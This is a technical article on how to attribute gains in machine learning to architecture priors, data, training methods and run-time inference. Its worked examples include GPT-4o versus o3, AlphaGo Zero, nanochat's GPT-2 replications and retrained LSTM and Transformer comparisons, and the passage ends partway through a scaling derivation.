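# Attributing machine-learning progress to priors, inference and training methods

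## Priors, inference and training methods, and how progress is measured

In machine learning, a system learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These systems have improved quickly, usually for several reasons at once. A new model may differ from the old one in its design, its data, how and for how long its makers trained it, and how much computation it uses for each answer. Attributing progress means working out how much each of these changes contributed to the improvement.

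OpenAI released the language models GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. On a capability index that the AI company Anthropic computes, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, the two models had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts problems and a grader rewards the good attempts. The best guess in AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that OpenAI combined reinforcement learning with further training on high-quality data. o3 also writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which GPT-4o does not normally do. There is also some chance that o3 learned partly from the outputs of a larger model, GPT-4.5, according to an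 essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. There is no public breakdown of how much each of these changes contributed to the 22-point gain.

Forecasters want to separate the factors' contributions because the factors may grow at different rates. A company can plan to buy ten times as many chips, but it cannot plan when someone will discover a better training method. The factors also have different limits, such as electricity and money for computation, and the supply of good text and gradable problems for data.

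### The factors

A prior is what a model design favours before it has any data. The word comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as the revision of beliefs. If f is a candidate rule that links inputs to outputs, and D is the data, then Bayes' theorem gives

p(f | D) ∝ p(D | f) · p(f)

Here p(f), the prior, is the plausibility of each rule before seeing the data; p(D | f) is the probability of the data if the rule holds; and p(f | D), the posterior, is the plausibility of the rule after seeing the data. Nobody writes down p(f) for a modern neural network, but the network's architecture and the random starting values of its weights imply one. If the starting values are drawn many times, some rules turn up far more often than others. Researchers also call this tendency an inductive bias.

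The standard example is the convolutional network, a design for images. It slides one small filter across the whole picture and applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that has learned to detect an eye in the top left corner also detects one in the bottom right, even if no training picture had an eye there. A layer that connects every pixel of a 32-by-32 grey image to every point of an output of the same size has 1,048,576 weights, while a convolutional layer with a single 3-by-3 filter has nine. Those nine weights can express only a tiny fraction of the functions that the million can, but the restriction suits photographs because a cat can appear anywhere in the frame and still be a cat. It could hurt performance on scanned forms, where the same digits mean a date in one box and a price in another.

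Huszar, in *The Holy Grail of Deep Learning*, makes the same case about size. A machine with built-in invariance to scale can learn from fewer pictures of a fish, because it doesn't need to see the fish at many distances. Huszar thinks that priors of this kind allow progress beyond what growth in data and computing power can bring. For language models, the evidence leans the other way. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that growth in computation contributed more to progress between 2012 and 2023 than all improvements in algorithms together, and better priors are only a part of those improvements.

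Changing the training data can improve a model without any change in its design. A network trained on a million photographs from all hours will do better at night than an identical network trained on a million daylight photographs. In language models, according to Epoch AI, the corresponding change has been from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models.

The training method is what a model learns to do and how it learns to do it. Suppose we want a language model to learn to multiply 17 by 24. Next-word prediction raises the probability of whatever words followed "17 times 24" in a training document, whether or not they are correct. Imitation raises the probability of a teacher's worked solution. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a checker accepts those that end in 408, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. The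 architecture can be the same in all three methods. Settings such as the learning rate and the length of the run make up a separate factor, the training recipe.

The word "inference" causes confusion because two communities use it differently. In the Bayesian tradition, it means computing what the data imply about unknown quantities, including a model's parameters. A forum discussion, *Looking for insights from machine learning*, uses the word in this older sense. The person asking lists the choices that make machine learning hard: input features, the functional form of the model, the cost function, and the algorithm that minimises the cost. A respondent adds inference, arguing that it requires more computation as models grow more complicated, so researchers often settle for a simpler model than they would like. If so, a better inference method can bring progress indirectly, by making a richer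 prior practical to use.

Engineers who run language models use "inference" differently, to mean the work a trained model does to produce an answer. Below, "fitting procedure" means the algorithm that finds a model's parameters from data, such as gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step in the direction that reduces error. "Run-time inference" means the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer, including search, repeated attempts and long written reasoning.

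### Measures of performance

Any attribution inherits the strengths and faults of its yardstick. For language models the most basic one is loss on held-out text, meaning text that the developers kept out of training. Before each token (a word or a piece of one) the model assigns a probability to everything that could come next, and the loss is the average surprise at what did come:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens)

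A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss L of ln 4, about 1.39. Its perplexity, e^L, would be 4, meaning it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist argued for loss as a common measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and released figures for the company's own models. A summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. The loss figures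 show the acceleration but not its cause, since a better architecture, cleaner data and a larger training run would each lower loss.

Pretraining loss also leaves out whatever happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage at all, and Pachocki's essay acknowledges that written reasoning does not lower perplexity. Anthropic's figures, as relayed by the Chinese commentary 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, show how far loss and index scores can diverge. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but their index scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than any of them, 0.876, but an index score of only 137.

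A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the usual score is the share of tasks a model gets right. This is closer to what people want from a model. But benchmarks become less useful over time, because models reach the top of a typical one within one to three years, by Epoch AI's estimate, and developers can tune their models to a popular test. Points on different benchmarks are also hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, ask how ten points of accuracy on a mathematics test compare with ten points on a multiple-choice knowledge test, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

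Elo ratings, which chess players devised to rank one another, avoid the ceiling. A person compares answers from two models and picks the better one, and the ratings R are set so that model A beats model B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 to winning 91%. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) first predicted a future model's Elo, then used it to predict the model's benchmark score. Elo measures which answers voters prefer, and voters may favor a pleasant manner as well as correctness.

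The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them in Epoch AI's description. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m gets a capability C_m, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

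A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models near that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A rise in ECI from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. No model has to take every test, because models that took several link the benchmarks to one another.

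Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In principle, ten points are the same step anywhere on the scale, but that equality comes from the logistic formula, and equal steps do not necessarily have equal practical value. When the index launched, Epoch AI noted that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete. A highly specialised model can score low despite great skill in its field, and tuning models to benchmarks inflates the index along with the benchmark scores it combines. The ECI is still convenient for attribution because its fit uses no information about compute or release dates. Analysts can therefore examine how capability varies with either without having assumed the answer.

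### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

None of these units says how big an improvement is in terms of something a developer could have bought instead. Training compute can, because researchers have found that loss falls with it in a regular way. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The regularity, called a scaling law, is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−a)

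The loss L of a model trained with compute C is the sum of a floor E and a remainder. No amount of compute removes the floor, because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder shrinks by a fixed factor each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. The constants A and a come from fitting the curve to real training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the floor at 1.9 in its experiments. Suppose for illustration that a is 0.1 and that a run with this floor ends with a loss of 2.90. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to about 2.69, and a hundred times would lower it to about 2.53.

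An analyst can use such a curve to restate any improvement as compute. Davidson and colleagues call the result the compute-equivalent gain. In their definition, the analyst trains one model by the old method and another by the new, each with compute C and as efficiently as its method allows, and records their performance. The analyst then estimates C′, the compute that the old method would need to match the new result. The gain is C′/C. If the old method needs 10^21 FLOP for a result that the new one reaches with 2.5 × 10^20, the gain is 4.

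Under the scaling law, if a new method lowers A to A′ and leaves E and a unchanged, the compute gain is (A/A′)^(1/a) at every scale. Cutting the reducible part of the loss by a tenth has the same effect as using 2.9 times as much compute when a is 0.1, or 8.2 times as much when a is 0.05. A small error in the fitted exponent therefore causes a large error in the estimated gain. If the new method changes the exponent, the gain varies with compute.

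Epoch AI defines effective compute as the compute-equivalent gain times the training compute used. A run of 10^21 FLOP with the new method above has an effective compute of 4 × 10^21 FLOP. If the developer also uses ten times as much training compute as before, effective compute rises fortyfold. Since logarithms turn products into sums, one can attribute 62% of the rise to the additional compute (log 10 / log 40) and 38% to the method. This split holds only if the gain of 4 applies at both sizes and neither change alters the effect of the other.

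The size of a gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain exceeds 20. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement, so the gain is 1. For InstructGPT, which learned from human demonstrations and preferences, the estimates range from 1 on many language tests to more than 3,900 on following instructions. If the old method cannot do a task at all, the gain has no sensible value.

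The measure includes only training compute. Prompting a model to reason step by step requires no training, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that on some mathematics problems it improves performance as much as increasing training compute about 9 times. However, it can also require up to ten times as much computation per answer. They list this extra computation in a separate column.

### Experiments and outside attribution

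One way to measure a factor's contribution is to change it and hold the others fixed. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a small Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They swapped one component at a time, such as the activation function, the normalisation or the optimiser, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. This kind of experiment, called an ablation, supports causal conclusions about the models tested. But these models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters in the scaling runs, and few people outside the leading companies could afford to repeat the experiment at full size.

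Outside attribution uses public data on past systems and requires no new training runs. For each model, it needs an estimate of training compute, a measure of capability and a release date. Ho and colleagues assembled more than 200 published language-model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A simpler version compares two models of different ages. For example, Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but does far better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The difference implies that efficiency improved by a factor of between 2 and 5 per year.

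The same approach can extend the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 to a whole population of models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how fast the ECI rises among open-weight reasoning models built on equally good base models (models as they stand after pretraining). It rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%. This suggests that what happens after pretraining plays a large role, at least among open models, though the result does not separate the training method from later data or longer reasoning at run time.

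Outside attribution has a great advantage over ablation because it studies systems at their real size. Its weakness is that the changes were not assigned at random. The laboratories with the most compute may also have had the best methods and data, and a statistical model that ignores this can attribute one factor's effect to another. The two approaches can produce very different estimates. Ho and colleagues used the historical record to estimate a total efficiency gain of a factor of about 22,000 from 2012 to 2023, while the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested account for less than a factor of 10 at small scale.

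## Deciding what counts as an architecture, inference or training gain

Estimates of the same history can differ widely, partly because analysts make different decisions before they measure anything. They have to choose two systems to compare, a measure of performance, a unit (arithmetic operations, money or hours) and a rule for crediting each change to a factor. Any of these decisions can shift a large share of the credit from one factor to another.

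### Choices that come before measuring

GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is a good test case because people keep matching it for less money. In January 2026, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reported that his small open-source training program, nanochat, had produced a model that matched the largest GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI's training run had cost about $43,000 at the prices of the time. Karpathy compared the models on CORE, a combined score on 22 benchmarks.

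The training cost fell about 600-fold, the training time fell 55-fold, from 168 hours to 3.04, and the number of operations fell perhaps 22-fold. The new run took 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, and GPT-2 took about 9.6 × 10^20 if OpenAI made ten passes through its training text, a number it never published. The cost reflects the falling price of chips, and the time depends on how many chips run in parallel, but the operation count leaves out both. If a new architecture had cut the operations needed by a factor of 5, it would earn 52% of the credit for the fall in operations on a logarithmic scale, but only 25% of the credit for the fall in cost.

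A change can be a gain when measured in one unit and a loss in another. In February 2026, Karpathy switched most of nanochat's layers to 8-bit arithmetic. Each training step then improved the model slightly less but ran much faster, and the time to match GPT-2 fell from 3.04 hours to 2.91. An analyst who counted operations instead of hours would record a loss, because each step improved the model less.

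The measure of performance matters as much as the unit. In March 2026 nanochat's training time fell again, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mainly because of a new training dataset, ClimbMix. The gain shows clearly in CORE but not in loss on held-out text, because that text now came from ClimbMix too, so the new losses weren't comparable with the old ones. But CORE is noisy. When Karpathy ran the same command seven times, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565.

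How much is left to gain depends on the starting system. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) guesses that engineering work on fixed hardware could yield a 20× improvement over an early, hasty implementation, and perhaps 3× over one that engineers have already spent months improving.

Analysts need a rule for assigning credit when one change involves two factors. The 8-bit run depended on chips that do 8-bit arithmetic quickly and on code that kept the model learning at that precision. An analyst can credit the chips, credit the code, or make a joint entry, but has to apply the same rule throughout.

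### AlphaGo Zero

Few systems have had their gains analysed as thoroughly as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) reports the results of varying its architecture, training method and use of search. The obvious predecessor for comparison is AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

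AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for every possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. A tree search then looks ahead. It simulates many lines of play from the current position, and at each step of a line it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is the position, Q is the average estimate from the lines already searched through the move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of earlier visits. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Early on, the search follows P, and later it relies more on Q. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the path. In a match, the program plays the most-visited move.

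AlphaGo Lee used separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions, each a plain stack of 12 convolutional layers. AlphaGo Zero used one network for both jobs, built from 20 residual blocks, each of which adds its input to its output. To measure the effect of these architectural changes, Silver and colleagues tested all four combinations of separate or merged networks and plain or residual layers. They trained each on the same 2 million games and gave each the same search with five seconds per move. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more.

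That comparison nearly isolates the effect of architecture, with two reservations. The residual networks were also much deeper, so size may account for part of the first 600. The test also fixed the time per move, so a faster network could search more positions, and Silver and colleagues attribute part of the gain from merging to this efficiency. If they had fixed the number of simulated lines instead, the measured architecture gain would not have included that part.

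To test the training method, "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" also trained AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict human moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. The player that learned from games against itself overtook the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, but it was worse at predicting professional moves, getting 49.0% right against 54.3% for the human-trained network. The two networks learned from different games as well as by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. It also didn't hold computation equal, because AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations to choose each move of its own training games, whereas the human games already existed.

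To measure the effect of search, the researchers used a larger network with 40 residual blocks, trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games. It reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it played the move it rated most probable. This 2,130-point difference makes search look far more important than architecture.

These figures do not add up to AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee. Architecture and search together come to more than 3,300 points, but AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, only 1,446 points below AlphaGo Zero. Switching search off compares AlphaGo Zero with a weaker version of itself, so the result is not part of its gain over AlphaGo Lee, which also used search. Subtracting the 1,200 points for architecture from 1,446 does not show that self-play and a better search contributed the remaining 250 or so. The four-network test used smaller networks than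 the final tournament, and all four had learned from AlphaGo Zero's games. The two programs also ran on different hardware, AlphaGo Lee on 48 of Google's TPU chips and AlphaGo Zero on four.

The architecture accounts for none of AlphaGo Zero's gain if the comparison starts from AlphaGo Master instead. Master had the same architecture and reinforcement-learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games and it used handcrafted features. It was rated 4,858, which is 327 points below AlphaGo Zero.

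### When search produces the training data

Even the rating of 3,055 owes a great deal to search. During training, AlphaGo Zero played against itself, using search to choose every move. For each position it stored the share of visits that the search had given to each move, π, and the eventual winner of the game, z. Gradient descent then adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a ln p_a + c‖θ‖²

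where v is the network's estimate of the winner and p its move probabilities. The first term penalises wrong estimates of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's choices. The last term keeps the parameters small. The network thus learned to produce in one step what the search had needed 1,600 simulations to find. The improved network then guided a stronger search, which produced better targets for the next round. DeepMind (2017) described the program as becoming its own teacher.

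Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network played about as well as AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version, which was rated 3,144 Elo with search running on 176 GPUs. But the network had been trained by self-play with search, so turning search off for a match measures only what search adds during play. To measure search's whole contribution, DeepMind would have needed to train another network by self-play without it.

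How much credit each factor gets for AlphaGo Zero depends on the rule used. Dividing credit by component would credit search for its role in both training and the match, while dividing it by stage would credit the training method for everything that happened before the match. The self-play games could also count as data. A reader who replied to Byrnes argued that AlphaGo Zero is purely an algorithmic improvement, because a better algorithm generated the games. This rule is defensible, but under it almost any text that a model writes for training would count as an algorithmic gain, and the data factor would cover only what people write.

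Language models now raise the same problem in several forms. With synthetic data, one model uses run-time computation to write explanations or worked solutions, and another model trains on them. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Byrnes also includes distillation from more thinking time to less, which closely resembles what AlphaGo Zero's network did. In reinforcement learning on long reasoning, a model reasons at length both during training and in use. If o3 answered without its reasoning, the drop in its score would have the same flaw as the 2,130 points, because o3 learned from long reasoning during training.

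The most workable rule is to classify computation by when it happens. Computation done before the model is finished counts as training, even if it is used for search or written reasoning, and computation used to produce an answer counts as run-time inference. Developers can track their computation this way, but any gain from using a better search method during training counts as a training gain. A forecaster who wants to know the full effect of better search methods therefore needs a separate estimate.

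### Byrnes's categories and the dispute over double counting

Byrnes sorts the progress of language models since about 2018 into five categories:

- Learning algorithms, such as architectures and optimisers. Apart from the Transformer itself, he puts their effect at less than 10× in training efficiency, or roughly 30% a year.
- Methods that let a model handle long documents without running out of memory. He thinks these are very important but has no figure for them.
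- Optimisations for a particular set of chips and a particular training run, such as faster code. These save money and time but not operations.
- Better data, including work by paid experts, filtered text, synthetic data and distillation.
- Changes that he doesn't think one can express as efficiency, including reinforcement learning, long reasoning, tools and the ability to handle images.

Byrnes gets the 10× figure by roughly multiplying three estimates: up to 3× for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), less than 1.5× for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and a guess of 2× for the tricks they left out. His categories also don't match the split into priors, inference and training methods. One combines architectures with the procedures that fit them, and another combines reinforcement learning with the reasoning a model does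 at run time.

Byrnes drew up the categories partly to make sense of an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei guessed that improvements now make training cheaper by "maybe ~4x/year". Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting, and gives a hypothetical example involving chip utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Anthropic runs its chips at 60% of their peak, then buys more chips, and the extra communication between them causes delays that cut utilisation to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. This makes the larger cluster 1.5 times as productive, and the company might record a 1.5× algorithmic gain.

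Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips at 60% utilisation, which is equivalent to 600 fully used chips. It doubles the number of chips to 2,000, and utilisation falls to 40%, equivalent to 800 fully used chips. Its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%, equivalent to 1,200. The company has doubled its computation, but an analyst who multiplies 2× for the chips by 1.5× for the engineering gets 3×, because the analyst has counted the recovery in utilisation and left out the earlier fall. Byrnes would count the whole doubling as compute. That gives the right total but hides the engineers' work, without which computation would have grown by only a third.

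Published figures suggest that much engineering goes into keeping utilisation steady as training runs use more chips. In a list that another reader posted in reply to Byrnes, utilisation was 30% on a single chip for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022, and between 38% and 55% for three runs on 12,000 or more chips in 2024 and 2025. Outsiders who measure efficiency as performance per unit of peak computing power would see little of that work.

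In Byrnes's second example, a new chip handles lower-precision arithmetic. Engineers adapt the training code to it, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.3. This gain can be counted twice, once as better hardware and once as a better algorithm.

Whether Amodei made this mistake depends on what he meant the 4× to cover. He starts from his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year, notes that progress has probably sped up since and that the old figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account", and then guesses 4×. In the same passage, he lists better architectures, more efficient ways of running a model and new generations of chips, and he gives his examples in dollars. The natural reading is that all these sources together cut the cost of training a model of fixed quality by 4× a year. The figure leaves out reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Amodei treats separately as a change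 in what developers scale up.

On this reading, the estimate itself counts nothing twice, but a forecaster who takes it for algorithmic progress alone and multiplies it by hardware progress counts hardware twice. If chip performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, the rate that Byrnes takes from Epoch AI, then the 4× estimate leaves about 3.1× for everything else. Multiplying 4× by 1.3× would give 5.2×.

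Byrnes also objects to the size of the estimate, and this objection is harder to answer. Gains of 4× a year for seven years would multiply efficiency by about 16,000. Byrnes thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000×, even on a cautious reading, but can't find improvements that would add up to that much. Another reader pointed out that Amodei gave 4× as the current rate and never applied it to all seven years, but Byrnes doubts that progress was much slower in 2020, when more of the easy improvements were still available.

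### Two accounts of the falling cost of GPT-2

Byrnes tested his account on nanochat's 600-fold cost reduction. He suggested 6× from hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisations and 8× from better data, which multiply to 600. A month later, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach broke down the cost reduction for an earlier replication, which Karpathy had trained for $672 in 2024. Gundlach put the original cost at $43,000 to $50,000 and used the higher figure. He attributed 10× to hardware, 3× to fewer operations and the rest to software that made better use of the chips. The table gives each factor's share of the cost reduction on a logarithmic scale.

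| | Byrnes | Gundlach |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost | $43,000 to $73, about 600× | $50,000 to $672, about 74× |
| Hardware | 6× (28%) | 10× (53%) |
| Fewer operations | 40×: learning algorithms 5×, data 8× (58%) | 3× (26%) |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5× (14%) | about 2.5×, the remainder (21%) |

The two accounts end with different models and use different tests. Karpathy's 2024 model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, and the 2026 model matched GPT-2 on CORE.

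Gundlach gives the remainder as 2.25, but dividing $50,000 by 10, by 3 and by $672 gives about 2.5. He probably used the hardware factor of 11 from his appendix instead of 10, which gives 2.25.

A larger problem is that the hardware factor relies on a chip speed that ordinary training does not use. Gundlach compares a Google TPU that did 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour with an NVIDIA H100 that does 1,979 trillion for $3.44. NVIDIA marks the H100 figure with an asterisk because it applies only with sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros in the network's weights. In a datasheet for the same chip, NVIDIA (2024) lists the speeds without sparsity as half as high. Halving the speed cuts the hardware factor to about 5.5 and raises the remainder to about 4.5. Hardware's share falls from 53% to 40%, and the share for better use of the chips rises from 21% to 35%.

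The factor of 3 for operations is largely a guess, because it depends on how many times OpenAI went through GPT-2's training text. Gundlach assumes ten. Other estimates include 12, which one paper attributes to GPT-2's authors, 20 and 100. Gundlach rejects 20 partly because it would push the remainder below 1, which would imply that engineers had become worse at using chips. Choosing the assumption this way may be sensible, but it makes the remainder weaker evidence of how much software improved. Gundlach warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four, which would put the remainder anywhere from nothing to about 10.

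Byrnes's split is based on even less measurement, and he offers it only as a check that his picture is plausible. The $73 is the actual cost of renting one machine for three hours. The 6× for hardware is Epoch AI's general trend of 30% a year over seven years. Byrnes estimated the 5× and the 2.5×, and the 8× is the remaining factor needed to reach 600. He has reason to expect data to contribute a lot, since GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat used a carefully selected collection of educational text. But nobody measured the contribution by training nanochat's model on GPT-2's data. The closest measurement comes from nanochat's later switch to ClimbMix, when it became about 1.4 times as fast on the same machine, but Karpathy changed the model's size in the same step.

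The operation count in nanochat's log allows a partial check. Better algorithms and better data both save operations, so Byrnes's 5× and 8× imply a 40-fold fall. If OpenAI made ten passes through its training text, the fall would be 22-fold; a 40-fold fall would require about 18 passes. At 18 passes, Gundlach's original hardware factor leaves a remainder of only about 1.4. Using the H100's speed without sparsity gives a hardware factor of 5.5, close to Byrnes's 6, and a remainder of 2.5, the same as his figure for optimisations. The two accounts can therefore agree only if OpenAI made about 18 passes.

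## Measuring architecture gains by retraining old and new models

Both accounts of GPT-2's falling cost had to guess how much better algorithms contributed, because nobody had trained the old and new designs under the same conditions. Retraining removes much of the guesswork. A researcher trains the old architecture and the new one from scratch and keeps everything else the same:

1. Fix the training text, the held-out test text and the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Loss per token depends on how the tokeniser cuts the text, so losses from different tokenisers aren't comparable.
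2. Choose several compute budgets, such as 10^16, 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP.
3. At each budget, tune each architecture separately and with equal effort. This includes the learning rate and the split of the budget between a larger model and more text.
4. Repeat the best runs with new random starting values, to learn how much the loss varies by chance.
5. Plot each architecture's best loss against compute. The horizontal distance between the curves is the compute-equivalent gain.

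Training each design only once gives one point on its scaling curve, which can't show whether the gap between the designs widens or narrows with scale. Tuning takes most of the effort, and a researcher who tunes one design better than the other can wrongly conclude that the worse design is better.

### Well-tuned LSTMs against newer designs

Before the Transformer, the usual baseline for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Two designs from 2016, the recurrent highway network and the NAS cell, had beaten it in published results. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) retrained all three with the same number of parameters and used the same automatic tuner to choose each design's learning rate, regularisation and a few other settings.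 The table shows perplexity (lower is better) on Penn Treebank, a small benchmark of newspaper text.

| Design | Earlier published result | After equal tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

In the published results, replacing an LSTM with a recurrent highway network gains 3.6 points. When both are tuned equally, the replacement loses 3.9 points, and Melis and colleagues consider a difference of 1.0 reliable. The LSTM improved by 10.7 points with the same kind of cell, although some of this came from trying several depths and adding connections that skip layers. The highway network improved by only 3.2 points. Melis and colleagues think its inventors had probably tuned it more thoroughly to begin with, but they couldn't rule out that their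 own set-up favoured LSTMs.

Settings that suit one dataset can also do poorly on another. On Wikitext-2, which is about twice as large as Penn Treebank, a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2. That 10.4-point difference is larger than the 9.7-point difference between the best LSTM and the highway network on Wikitext-2. On a third dataset, all three designs scored nearly the same.

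The tuner needed about 1,500 trials to tune one four-layer LSTM this well, and running that many on a large modern model would take too much compute. Researchers therefore tune small models and assume that the settings, or a trend in them, will carry over to larger ones.

### LSTMs and Transformers at several scales

Gundlach and colleagues retrained models to look for the changes that made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran the experiments on eight GPUs, using web text from the C4 dataset. In tests that swapped one component at a time, the Transformer had 3.6 million parameters and the target loss was 5.3, a perplexity of about 200, so these models were still poor at predicting text.

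Moving normalisation from after each layer's main computation to before it gave the largest gain from a single component, 1.87×. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Plain stochastic gradient descent needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW, the usual optimiser. Rotary encoding, a way of marking each token's position, gave a 1.44× gain over the original method, and the SwiGLU activation function gave a 1.17× gain over its predecessor. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. Rotary encoding may help more in practice, because researchers developed it for long texts and these models processed only 128 tokens at a time.

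Gundlach and colleagues also compared their results with published ones and found that papers introducing an improvement reported much larger gains than later papers that used it as one baseline among several. Melis and colleagues' results suggest that inventors may tune their own design more carefully than the designs they compare it with, which could be one reason for the difference.

Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs for the tests at several scales. The Modern Transformer has all the newer components. The Retro Transformer is close to the original 2017 design and uses the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The third is a one-layer LSTM with most settings taken from Melis and colleagues. The researchers trained each design at eight widths, with model sizes ranging from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the Transformers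 and 11.2 million for the LSTM. They used 40 training tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate at four or more sizes, with equal effort for each design, and used the trend to set it at the other sizes.

The Modern and Retro Transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate. The Modern one was more efficient by a roughly constant factor, which was much smaller than the product of the gains from its separate components. The LSTM improved more slowly, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the Modern Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. According to Epoch AI, the two targets in the paper's first version corresponded to about 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so the gap more than tripled while compute rose about thirtyfold.

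Other evidence on this point is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which Transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs. They also cite a translation study in which several designs, including a hybrid of the two, improved at similar rates with more data.

### How a gain grows with nothing invented

An improvement is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. This happens whenever two scaling curves have different exponents. Suppose that an old and a new design have the same floor E, and that their reducible losses meet at C₀ = 10^15 FLOP, where both equal r:

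old design: L − E = r · (C/C₀)^(−0.08)

new design: L − E = r · (C/C₀)^(−0.10)

Let the old design train with compute C, and let the new one reach the same loss with C/g, so that g is the gain. Equal losses require

(C/C₀)^0.08 = (C/(g · C₀))^0.10

Raising both sides to the tenth power and solving for g gives

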